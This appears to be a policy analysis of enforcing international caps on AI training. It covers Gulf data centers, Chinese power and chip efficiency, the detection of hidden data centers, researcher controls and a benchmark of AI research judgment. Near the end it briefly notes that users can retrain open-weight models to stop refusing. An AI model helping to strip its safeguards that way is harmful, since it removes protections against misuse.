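| 5 GW, the whole Abu Dhabi campus | 1.6 million | 4 million | 1.3 × 10^28 |

The result depends on the power assumed for each chip. At 2 kW, Stargate UAE would have 1.25 million H100-equivalents, and at 4 kW about 625,000. With either figure, the finished cluster could exceed Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP in a single 90-day run. The table may also understate what these sites could do, because some of Humain's 27,000 chips will be Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin type, which is faster than a GB300.

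The first 200 MW would take about 18 days to reach 10^26 and about six months to reach the 10^27 cap. About 130 GB300s, using 0.4 MW, could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 in 90 days. From the day it began, a regime with MIRI's limit would need both Gulf governments to join, or some other way to inspect even their smaller data centers. A regime with the 10^27 cap could wait a little longer.

Stargate UAE would hold less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing power if the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. A coalition could therefore cover 98 percent of that computing power without including Stargate UAE and still fail to enforce its cap.

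### Conditions on the chips

In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centers in the United States built by Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). The investment gives the US government some leverage, because the government could freeze Emirati assets in the United States if the UAE broke its promises.

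The November 2025 approvals required G42 and Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, said it would monitor their compliance (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

The rule of July 2026 is looser but still has several conditions:

- An exporter can skip the license only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the approved list. Emirati state-owned companies and government contractors don't qualify automatically.
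- Companies with headquarters in China need a license even for chips they use in the UAE, as the bureau's guidance in May had made clear (Mondaq).
- Separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply, and an exporter breaks the law by going ahead with a sale despite knowing that a violation is likely.
- The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, unless the bureau decides otherwise. To keep them, the companies must either become American or apply again.

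Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define what it means to "become US companies". Little would change if the rule only required G42 to register an American subsidiary, but if G42 had to move its headquarters and accept American owners, the United States could regulate the company much as it regulates OpenAI.

The bureau has staff in the UAE who work with local authorities to stop smuggling. Remote use is harder to police, and critics of the July rule fear that Beijing could rent the computing power (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). The November 2026 rule on identifying the users of rented chips should help.

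But the July rule also removed a regular opportunity to check on G42. When the company needed licenses, officials argued over them, partly because it might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for that debate within the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the rule, citing reported concerns about sensitive technology being diverted to China. She also said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. If so, officials deciding on G42's chips work for a president with a financial connection to the company's owner.

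These conditions are meant to keep chips and computing power from China. They don't limit the size of the models that anyone trains in the Gulf, so they are another example of denial without restraint. A coalition that wanted to cap training could use the same list of approved users and reporting duties, and add a training limit to the terms.

### Attacks on data centers

The war that began in February 2026 showed that Gulf data centers are vulnerable to attack. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbors that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base,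 which hosts American troops and has been attacked.

The UAE is changing its plans, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Four people familiar with the matter said the 5 GW campus will probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, and underground sites, with the most sensitive ones inside mountains. The first phase will probably go ahead near the air base with some extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters couldn't determine how the changes would affect costs or timing.

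Dispersing the campus would make it harder to inspect. Inspectors would have to visit several sites instead of one, and satellites might reveal less about any that were underground. Stronger defenses against Iran would also work to some extent against anyone else, which would weaken the last resort in MIRI's draft treaty, bombing a country's data centers.

### Dependence and bargaining power

Some people expect the Gulf to stay within a coalition's reach because it depends on American chips. Humain has signed deals with AMD and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia to widen its choice of suppliers, but all three are American, so Washington could stop their sales together. Huawei is a poor alternative for now, since it can't make enough chips for its Chinese customers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia also need American help against Iran, including air defenses against missiles, which gives them a strong reason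 not to quarrel with Washington.

The opposite view is that the Gulf states have a lot to bargain with, and will have more once the chips are installed. The UAE has already obtained much better terms: in November 2025 G42 had permission to buy up to 35,000 chips, and eight months later it could buy as many as it liked. The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's role in the war with Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* also describes it as a reward for military help. Freifeld notes that the UAE is now the only country in its favored export group that doesn't belong to any international export control regime. Saudi Arabia also has money and energy but hasn't yet won the same terms, which suggests that the UAE's help in the war mattered a good deal.

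G42 is also becoming a supplier to other countries. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that it has agreed to install a supercomputer in India with chips from the American company Cerebras. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, calls frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). With published weights and its own chips, G42 could keep offering AI services even if American developers left, so it would have good commercial reasons to oppose a restriction on open-weight models.

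A Gulf government could also use installed chips to break an agreement. If the UAE took over a finished Stargate UAE and ran the chips at 40 percent utilization, it could pass 10^27 FLOP in about 36 days. A ban on further chip sales would come too late to prevent that. But the UAE would lose its American partners and risk its investments and military protection, so it would probably do this only if it valued the resulting model very highly or no longer trusted the United States.

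For now, dependence looks stronger, because most of the planned chips haven't arrived. By the conversion above, the 35,000 chips that G42 could buy under its 2025 approval would fill only about a tenth of Stargate UAE. A coalition that wanted the Gulf to accept a cap on training would do best to ask before delivering the rest of the chips. Washington will have a natural occasion to ask when G42's approval expires in April 2027, though the UAE could reasonably reply that American companies haven't accepted such a cap themselves.

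## Whether electricity and construction can make up for fewer chips

China is short of advanced chips, but it produces far more electricity than any other country and is expanding its supply much faster than the United States. Some people think this can offset American chip controls, because a data center with plenty of cheap power can make up for worse chips by running more of them. *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, describes a widening "electron gap" that Beijing is using to counter the controls. If that is right, a coalition that denies China chips would achieve less than it expects.

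### Chips or power, whichever runs out first

A country needs both chips and electricity, and the scarcer one sets the limit:

usable computing = the smaller of (chips × performance per chip) and (power × performance per watt)

The table compares two systems from 2025. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 Ascend 910C chips in 48 servers, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). Its main competitor, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, has 72 chips. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* gives their speeds at 16-bit precision as 300 petaflops for Huawei's system and 180 for Nvidia's. (One petaflop is 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100.) The power figures come from Shilov's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and the rest of the table is calculated from these numbers.

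| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power per petaflop | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW |
| Systems that 1 GW can run | 1,800 | 6,900 |
| Chips in those systems | 690,000 | 500,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 540,000 | 1.2 million |

Huawei's system therefore needs about 2.3 times as much power for each operation. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the gap at 2.5 times, using slightly different power figures. The table's figures include networking and storage but not cooling. If cooling and other losses added 20 percent to power use, a gigawatt would run about 570,000 Ascends instead of 690,000.

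Newer hardware probably hasn't closed the gap in power efficiency between Huawei and Nvidia. Most of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950s, each about half as fast as an H100. A 950 and its share of the servers and network could draw at most 0.93 kW to match the efficiency of the CloudMatrix 384, and at most 0.4 kW to match that of the GB200 system. If they drew 0.7 kW, a hypothetical figure, Huawei would still need 1.7 times as much power per operation as the GB200 system. Nvidia's GB300 is about as fast as the GB200 at 16-bit precision, so the comparison should be similar if its racks draw about the same power.

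Zuhair's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Chinese chips are 30 to 50 percent less efficient than Nvidia's H20. The H20 is itself a weakened chip, with less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, according to figures from the Council on Foreign Relations.

### When more power helps

Suppose a country has one gigawatt available for Ascend 910C chips. If it owns 1.4 million of them, it can run only half, so a second gigawatt would double its computing power. If it owns only 100,000, they will use less than 150 megawatts, so more electricity would add no computing power.

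China is short of chips but has ample electricity to run them. Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. Even if each drew as much power as a 910C does in the CloudMatrix system, together they would need only about 2.2 GW. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026), citing the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts China's generating capacity at about 3,400 GW, including 370 GW added in 2024. Much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which produce well below their maximum most of the time. But if the new plants averaged only a fifth of their maximum output, they would still supply 74 GW, more than 30 times what Huawei's chips would need.

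To match Nvidia's 2026 output with Huawei's 910C chips, China would need at least 28 million of them and 41 GW of power. It could probably find the power within a few years, but 28 million is almost 19 times as many chips as Huawei will make. Patel and colleagues also conclude that China is limited by chip supply rather than power.

Plentiful power still helps China get more out of the chips it has. Its companies can keep running old or inefficient chips that an American company short of electricity might scrap. Huawei can also spread its system over 16 racks and connect them with 6,912 optical transceivers, which use a lot of power but let 384 chips work closely together. Each of these chips, the 910C, has less than a third of the speed of Nvidia's chip, but Huawei's system is faster than Nvidia's because it has more than five times as many chips.

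China's advantage in electricity would matter more if the chip shortage eased. Epoch AI's high estimate for Huawei in 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which would need 22 to 34 GW at the CloudMatrix system's efficiency. China could probably supply that much power, though a country with a weaker grid would struggle to. So if the controls fail, a coalition that relies on denying chips should not expect a shortage of electricity to hold China back.

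### How China and the United States compare

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity added in 2024 | About 370 GW | Roughly 50 GW |
| Electricity used in a year | A little over 10,000 TWh | A little over 4,000 TWh |
| Expected growth in demand, 2026 | 5.5% | Close to 2% |
| Industrial electricity bills | About 30% lower | |

The growth forecasts come from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. At these rates, China's electricity consumption will rise by about 550 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026, more than all the world's data centers used in 2025. Bank of America analysts estimated the price difference, according to The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*.

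Cheaper electricity doesn't fully make up for Huawei's inefficiency. If Huawei's hardware uses 2.3 times as much power per operation and electricity in China costs 70 percent of the US price, the electricity for each operation would cost about 1.6 times as much in China as in the United States. *AI's bottleneck is power*, by ruima, gives a simplified estimate of 1.4 times. But Zuhair reports that Chinese subsidies have cut some data centers' power bills by up to half, which could make their electricity cheaper per operation than in the United States.

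The difference in electricity costs is small next to the price of the chips, which is roughly $25,000 for an H100. If American electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, running one H100-equivalent for a year would cost about $560 on the Nvidia system and $910 on Huawei's at the lower Chinese price, before any subsidy. A developer will care far more about whether and how soon it can get the power than about this $350 difference.

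American developers often can't get electricity quickly. The Daily Star reports that the generation projects waiting for grid connections add up to nearly twice the country's installed capacity. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in connection queues, including power plants, batteries and large users such as data centers, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency thinks better grid technology and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 GW of them in the near term.

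Some American developers are building their own gas-fired power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Satellite tracking in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* suggests that about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. A site without a reliable grid connection needs spare generators, so developers have to build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the site requires. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and the resulting shortage means on-site generation may be no faster than waiting for the grid. The IEA expects on-site generation to supply 15 to 27 GW to data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

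China builds power plants and power lines faster than the United States, but that hasn't yet given it more data centers. Bernstein analysts cited by the Daily Star found that China has lagged the United States in building them and in bringing computing power online. The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank, says that data centers use only 1.68 percent of China's electricity and that many stand idle. Local governments competed to build them, and some of the building was speculative. The formula would predict idle data centers in a country with more power than chips, though poor planning could produce the same result.

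Rystad Energy, a research firm, expects China's data center capacity to nearly double to 60 GW by 2030, according to Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?*. Lighter regulation and a large manufacturing base should help. Most data centers do ordinary computing, and AI chips need denser power and cooling than many older buildings can provide, so Chinese companies couldn't simply fill all 60 GW with AI chips. But 60 GW would be about twice what Huawei's chips would need even under Epoch AI's high estimate.

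### The IEA's November outlook

The IEA expects data centers to use about 1,000 TWh of electricity a year by 2030 under current government policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). It had earlier projected that their use would rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity, and that consumption by data centers built for AI would triple over the same period.

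The outlook, published in November 2026, forecasts that investors will spend about $4 trillion on data centers by 2030, roughly three quarters of it for AI, according to Jiemian News. In some of the main markets, the planned projects would need more electricity than everyone there now uses at the yearly peak, though developers won't build all of them.

Morales (2026) concludes in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the bottleneck is power grids rather than AI chips. That may be true for an American company that has chips but no building ready for them, but it isn't true everywhere. In its earlier analysis, the IEA also found a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which it expected to last through at least the end of 2027. More memory would mean more chips, which would help China immediately but might help an American company only if it could also get the power. A company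 that can't get enough power at home has a reason to build abroad, including in the Gulf.

### Electricity as a point of control

Morales counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about 50 GW, close to Britain's peak demand. At the power per chip assumed earlier for the Gulf, they could hold about 40 million H100-equivalents, four fifths of the world's estimated total at the end of 2026. A government can see such sites, and their owners usually need building permits and a grid connection. The government could refuse to connect a developer that hadn't accepted a limit on training, or cut off one that broke it. Cutting off power is much quicker than finding and removing the chips.

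But this only works if the host government wants to enforce the limit. Every country produces electricity, so a small group of states can't deny it to the others as they can deny EUV machines. A country outside the coalition could divert power from a factory to a data center, or build a power plant. Power equipment is the closest thing to a chokepoint. A few companies make most large gas turbines, and the IEA notes that China is a major source of critical inputs for power electronics and transformers. A coalition that tried to restrict this equipment might therefore lose more from Chinese retaliation than China lost from the restriction.

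On-site generation also weakens a government's control over domestic developers, because a company with its own gas plant can keep running after the grid operator disconnects it, although regulators could still cut off the gas.

### When a site stops being conspicuous

Tracking electricity use to find data centers may be more useful than denying them power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes looking for unusual consumption, either in grid data obtained by spies or with devices that measure activity on the grid. It also recommends infrared imaging, since chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

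How well this works depends on how much power a forbidden training run needs. The table uses the earlier assumptions of 90 days and 40 percent utilization, and again leaves out cooling. It assumes each H100 draws 1.3 kW, based on the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 of them draw about 130 MW.

| Training run (FLOP) | On H100s | On CloudMatrix 384s | On GB200 NVL72s |
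|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.4 MW | 0.6 MW | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 | 4 MW | 6 MW | 3 MW |
| 10^26 | 42 MW | 60 MW | 26 MW |
| 10^27 | 420 MW | 600 MW | 260 MW |

Satellites can generally spot a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten base this size on Joshua Clymer's test of software that picks out data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed the four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

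The difference comes mainly from cooling. A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but typically needs a row of cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which is very unusual for a building that small. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

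Data centers are also hard to identify from electricity records. They draw power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night, but cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could plausibly visit the larger ones one by one, but at the smaller size they would also have to rule out millions of ordinary commercial buildings that use about as much power.

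An inspector with a fast meter on the power line might be able to tell an AI data center from a cryptocurrency mine. The IEA notes that the load of AI servers can repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, which hourly billing records would miss. The owner could hide the swings with batteries, though, and many data centers are installing them anyway to protect the grid.

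The 10 MW figure comes from a single study that used public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state trying to hide its data centers could have secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. The state could put a site underground, or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. It could also generate the electricity secretly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

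Chips could also be hidden in a data center that its owner has already declared, where a few extra megawatts would attract little attention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing a practice from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms. Inspectors would need the host country's permission to enter.

A cap of 10^27 FLOP is fairly easy to monitor from outside, because a run that large needs hundreds of megawatts for three months, or about 100 MW for a year. A cap of 10^26 is harder to monitor, since a 10 MW site could reach it in about ten months. A run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 needs less than half a megawatt on H100s, far too little for satellites or power records to reveal reliably. To enforce that limit, members would have to rely on chip sales records, informants and inspections, so many more governments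 would need to cooperate.

An outsider with less efficient chips is easier to find because it needs more electricity for the same computing power. A 10 MW site could hold GB200s equivalent to about 12,000 H100s, but Huawei 910Cs equivalent to only 5,400, so denying China the better chips also makes secret Chinese data centers easier to detect. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that chips' performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could hold four times as much computing power after three years.

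## Whether scarce researchers limit who can build frontier AI

A state or firm outside the restriction that has enough chips and electricity still needs people who can train a frontier model. If such people are few and most work for a handful of companies, a restriction that binds those companies would cover much of the world's ability to build frontier AI, even if it missed some chips.

The employers of frontier AI researchers are concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them without academic partners, and universities built one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba contributed to about 40.

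But a frontier project needs few people. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, studied the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five research papers. The report on DeepSeek-V3, which appeared less than two years after the company was founded, credits about 150 people with research or engineering. Only 31 people are credited on all five papers.

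Scher and colleagues guess that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If the number is 20,000, a restriction would have to bind more than 19,850 of them, or 99.25 percent, to leave too few for a team of 150. This assumes that the remaining people could find each other and agree to work together, which is harder than pooling chips.

### How analysts count top researchers

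The best-known counts of AI researchers use conference papers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) sampled authors from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which accepted about a quarter of the papers submitted in 2022. MacroPolo treats these authors as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. But someone can write an excellent paper on medical images without knowing how to train a large language model, and the people who do know may publish little. According to Stanford HAI, the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 didn't release the training code.

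Citation counts favor older researchers and popular topics. The 265 people OpenAI credited on its o1 model averaged about 4,400 citations each, four times as many as DeepSeek's authors, but a few famous people account for most of that difference. The medians were much closer, at 338 for OpenAI and 249 for DeepSeek. By June 2026 the median for DeepSeek's authors had risen to 681, according to a Hoover Institution update, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's recent papers. The update also covered more authors.

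Author lists on model reports come closest to identifying the people who build frontier systems, but the list for DeepSeek-V3 also includes 30 people who labeled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance. Matching names to careers is also prone to error. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public research database, and their list of the DeepSeek authors' past and present American affiliations includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel-cell company. They also say that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although press profiles describe a career spent in China. The database probably merged some people who share a name. Such errors would mostly add foreign experience to people who have none, so more of DeepSeek's staff may be homegrown than the study found.

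Broader counts differ even on which country leads. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reports 30,000 AI researchers in China, far more than in any rival. Stanford HAI counts about 220,000 "AI authors and inventors" in the United States alone, because it includes people who contribute software, data or patents. A regime that registered researchers would first need to define who counts as one, and its definition could make the register many times larger or smaller.

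### Where researchers work and whether they move

The conference counts are flawed, but they use a similar method each time, so they show the trend fairly well. The 2025 figures come from The Economist's analysis, as reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

| Researchers with papers at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began their careers or took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
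| Work or study in China | 11% | 28% | About 37% |

The share of authors at American institutions fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022. The conference nearly doubled in size over the same period, so the smaller share doesn't mean that researchers were leaving the United States. If the number of authors grew as fast as the number of papers, the American total rose by a third while China's rose almost fivefold.

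A coalition without China would therefore leave out more than a third of these researchers. If the same share applied to the 20,000 people in the earlier example, China would have enough people for almost 50 teams the size of DeepSeek's. By comparison, Chinese companies held about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. A coalition can cut off China's supply of chips much more easily than its supply of researchers.

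Most researchers who have already settled in the United States stay. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

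But a single departure can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went back, founded Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3.

DeepSeek's staff seem to show the opposite pattern. The Hoover Institution's update covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose careers the institution could trace, 145 had only studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China. In the original study, 31 of the 49 authors with experience in the United States had spent just one year there.

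The two findings are compatible because they come from different samples. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were in the United States and looked at who left. The Hoover studies started with contributors to a Chinese company's papers, a group that would rarely include researchers who stayed in America. Almost by definition, the contributors who had once lived in America had mostly gone back. The Hoover figures are therefore weak evidence about how many Chinese researchers America loses, but good evidence that China can staff a frontier company mainly from its own universities. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates this by describing DeepSeek's team as entirely educated in China, since by Hoover's count nearly half had some affiliation abroad.

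America's ability to attract new researchers is less certain. According to City AM, nearly 70 percent of the 2025 conference's researchers with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China, about double the share in 2019. Stanford HAI reports that 89 percent fewer AI researchers and developers are moving to the United States than in 2017, but its detailed figures measure arrivals minus departures, which would also fall if more people left. This net inflow was still positive in 2025 but less than a tenth of its 2022 peak. The Stanford data leave out researchers in China, so they don't show how many still come from there.

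American policy may discourage some Chinese researchers from working in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays since 2018, and prosecutions of Chinese researchers that often failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

A CNAS paper quoted in The Washington Times (2025) recommends that the United States attract China's best researchers in a "weaponized brain drain," provided they work in nonsensitive fields. This could help a coalition that restricts AI, because a researcher who moved to a member country would come under its limits. But a cap on training would make member countries less attractive to anyone who wants to work at the frontier. Chinese companies already draw people home by offering frontier work, and they would draw more if that work were illegal in the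 United States.

### Controls on people

Researchers' knowledge is harder for a government to control than chips, which it can count, seize and switch off. Researchers can resign, and they can teach a method to students or friends and still know it themselves.

The closest American precedent is the 2022 licensing rule that led ASML to stop its American staff from serving Chinese customers. The rule covers citizens, permanent residents and anyone inside the United States. It was easier to enforce than a rule on AI research would be, because an engineer who services a lithography machine has to deal with a particular factory, often in person, while someone who advises a foreign AI team may need only a video call. MIRI's draft would still bar citizens of member countries from assisting banned research anywhere. A coalition without China could apply such a rule to its own citizens but not to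 the Chinese researchers who make up most of the staff at Chinese companies.

China has gone further, requiring leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval to travel abroad since early 2026. New rules that took effect on September 15 allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). These bans can apply to citizens who break export control or technology transfer rules, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026).

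Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had begun telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children need approval too, even for short trips. The measure isn't a complete travel ban, and it's unclear whether it applies to every restricted employee's family. Newtalk adds that officials expect to add people to the list over time.

One reason for the travel limits was Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, which Beijing later made Meta undo. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), summarizing the Bloomberg report, notes that the limits may push ambitious people to leave China before they become important enough to need permission to travel. If so, China could keep its current experts but lose some of its future ones.

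International human rights law recognizes a right to leave any country, including one's own. It allows exceptions for national security, but governments are supposed to limit these to what is necessary. It would be hard to show that stopping a researcher's relative from leaving is necessary if the relative knows nothing about AI.

These travel limits are a form of denial, since they keep expertise from foreigners without restricting what Chinese companies train. They could help China enforce a treaty, because officials already keep a list of the people whose work they would need to watch. But they could also make cheating harder to discover. MIRI's draft offers asylum to whistleblowers, which is little help to someone who can't leave the country or whose children have to stay behind.

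Governments can also pay researchers to do other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union and Japan funded a center in Moscow that gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research. A similar program for AI researchers would raise fewer questions about rights. It would have to compete with very high salaries, though a legal cap on training AI models would probably reduce what companies were willing to pay.

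### Restrictions on research itself

The most obvious precedent for MIRI's proposed ban on research toward superintelligence is American law on nuclear secrets, which treats information about weapon design as classified as soon as someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case about six months later, after another publication printed similar information.

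A ban on AI research would be harder to define. A method that makes training more efficient helps a medical model as much as a general-purpose one, and nobody can be sure in advance which discoveries will lead to superintelligence. Safety research depends on studying capable models, so a broad ban might stop some of it. American courts have treated computer code as speech, which would make a ban on publishing it hard to defend. Other countries may have fewer legal obstacles, but a ban that bound only researchers without constitutional protection would cover only a small share of researchers.

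A narrower rule could forbid publishing certain methods or running certain experiments. Inspectors who already monitor large clusters could check for banned experiments, since developers usually don't trust a new method until it works at scale. A ban on publishing would be even easier to impose on companies, which already withhold most of their training code. But outside researchers, who might notice dangerous progress, would then know even less about it. A publishing ban would also do little to stop small experiments on a few ordinary chips.

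The scarcity of skilled people can also help a restriction, because companies can't easily replace staff who object to a project. This gives the employees who signed the letter on pacing in July more influence over their companies.

### Whether AI can replace scarce researchers

Good researchers are hard to replace in large part because of their judgment in choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this compared with human experts.

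The benchmark has eight research tasks, in areas such as choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment in words but can't write or run the code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiment and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. Because every model uses the same agent, a model gains nothing from being a better programmer.

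Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour period. Participants saw their scores on one set of data, but the final result depended on another set they never saw.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia, and paid them to read about the relevant field first. At least two experts attempted each task, through the same coding agent, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. The main measure is

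compute multiplier = computing the best expert needed for a score ÷ computing the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, meaning that if the best expert took 40 hours of computing to reach a score, the model would typically need about 17. The 95 percent range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, or about 35 to 9 hours in this example. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

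The best models are getting much quicker at matching experts. Their multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. Models are getting better at surpassing experts only gradually. The quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled about every 15 months, with no clear acceleration.

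TasteVal also leaves out some of the hardest parts of research, because every task supplies the problem and a reliable score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts had their scores throughout, so the lower figure is biased against the model. The experiments were also tiny compared with those at companies that run thousands of chips in parallel.

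Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments by the models, and it classified none as having an important component new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions met that standard either, so the tasks may not have called for invention. The strongest experts were more careful in checking their results than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. They began by measuring how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

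The ability to judge which research is worth doing is hard to test because experts often disagree. Anthropic researchers built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with those answers 77 percent of the time. TasteVal doesn't measure this kind of judgment, so anyone relying on today's models would probably still want some experts to set a project's direction, though perhaps far fewer than before.

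### What matters more if AI does the research

Suppose AI let a new developer do with 15 people what took DeepSeek about 150. In the earlier example of 20,000 skilled people, a regime would have to bind more than 99.9 percent of them to prevent one such team. A treaty that relies on informants would also be harder to enforce, because the smaller team would have a tenth as many insiders who might report it.

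But the team would need more computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn price an H100 at $2.50 an hour, so the chip accounted for at most $100 of the $282 that each Opus 5.5 attempt cost. Most of the rest paid for running AI models. More computing can also improve an AI's judgment to some extent. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 percent and its cost by 53 percent, though the true efficiency gain could be zero. An outsider that replaced its human experts with AI would have to divide a limited supply of chips between the AI researchers and their experiments, so denying it chips would slow its research more than it does now.

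The outsider would also need a strong model. The developer of a closed model can refuse to serve a suspicious customer or train the model to decline certain work. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks. No one can withdraw an open-weight model, and its users can usually train it to stop refusing. If the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by about four months in research judgment, as they do in general capability, their multiplier would be about 0.9, and they would already be nearly as efficient as the experts.

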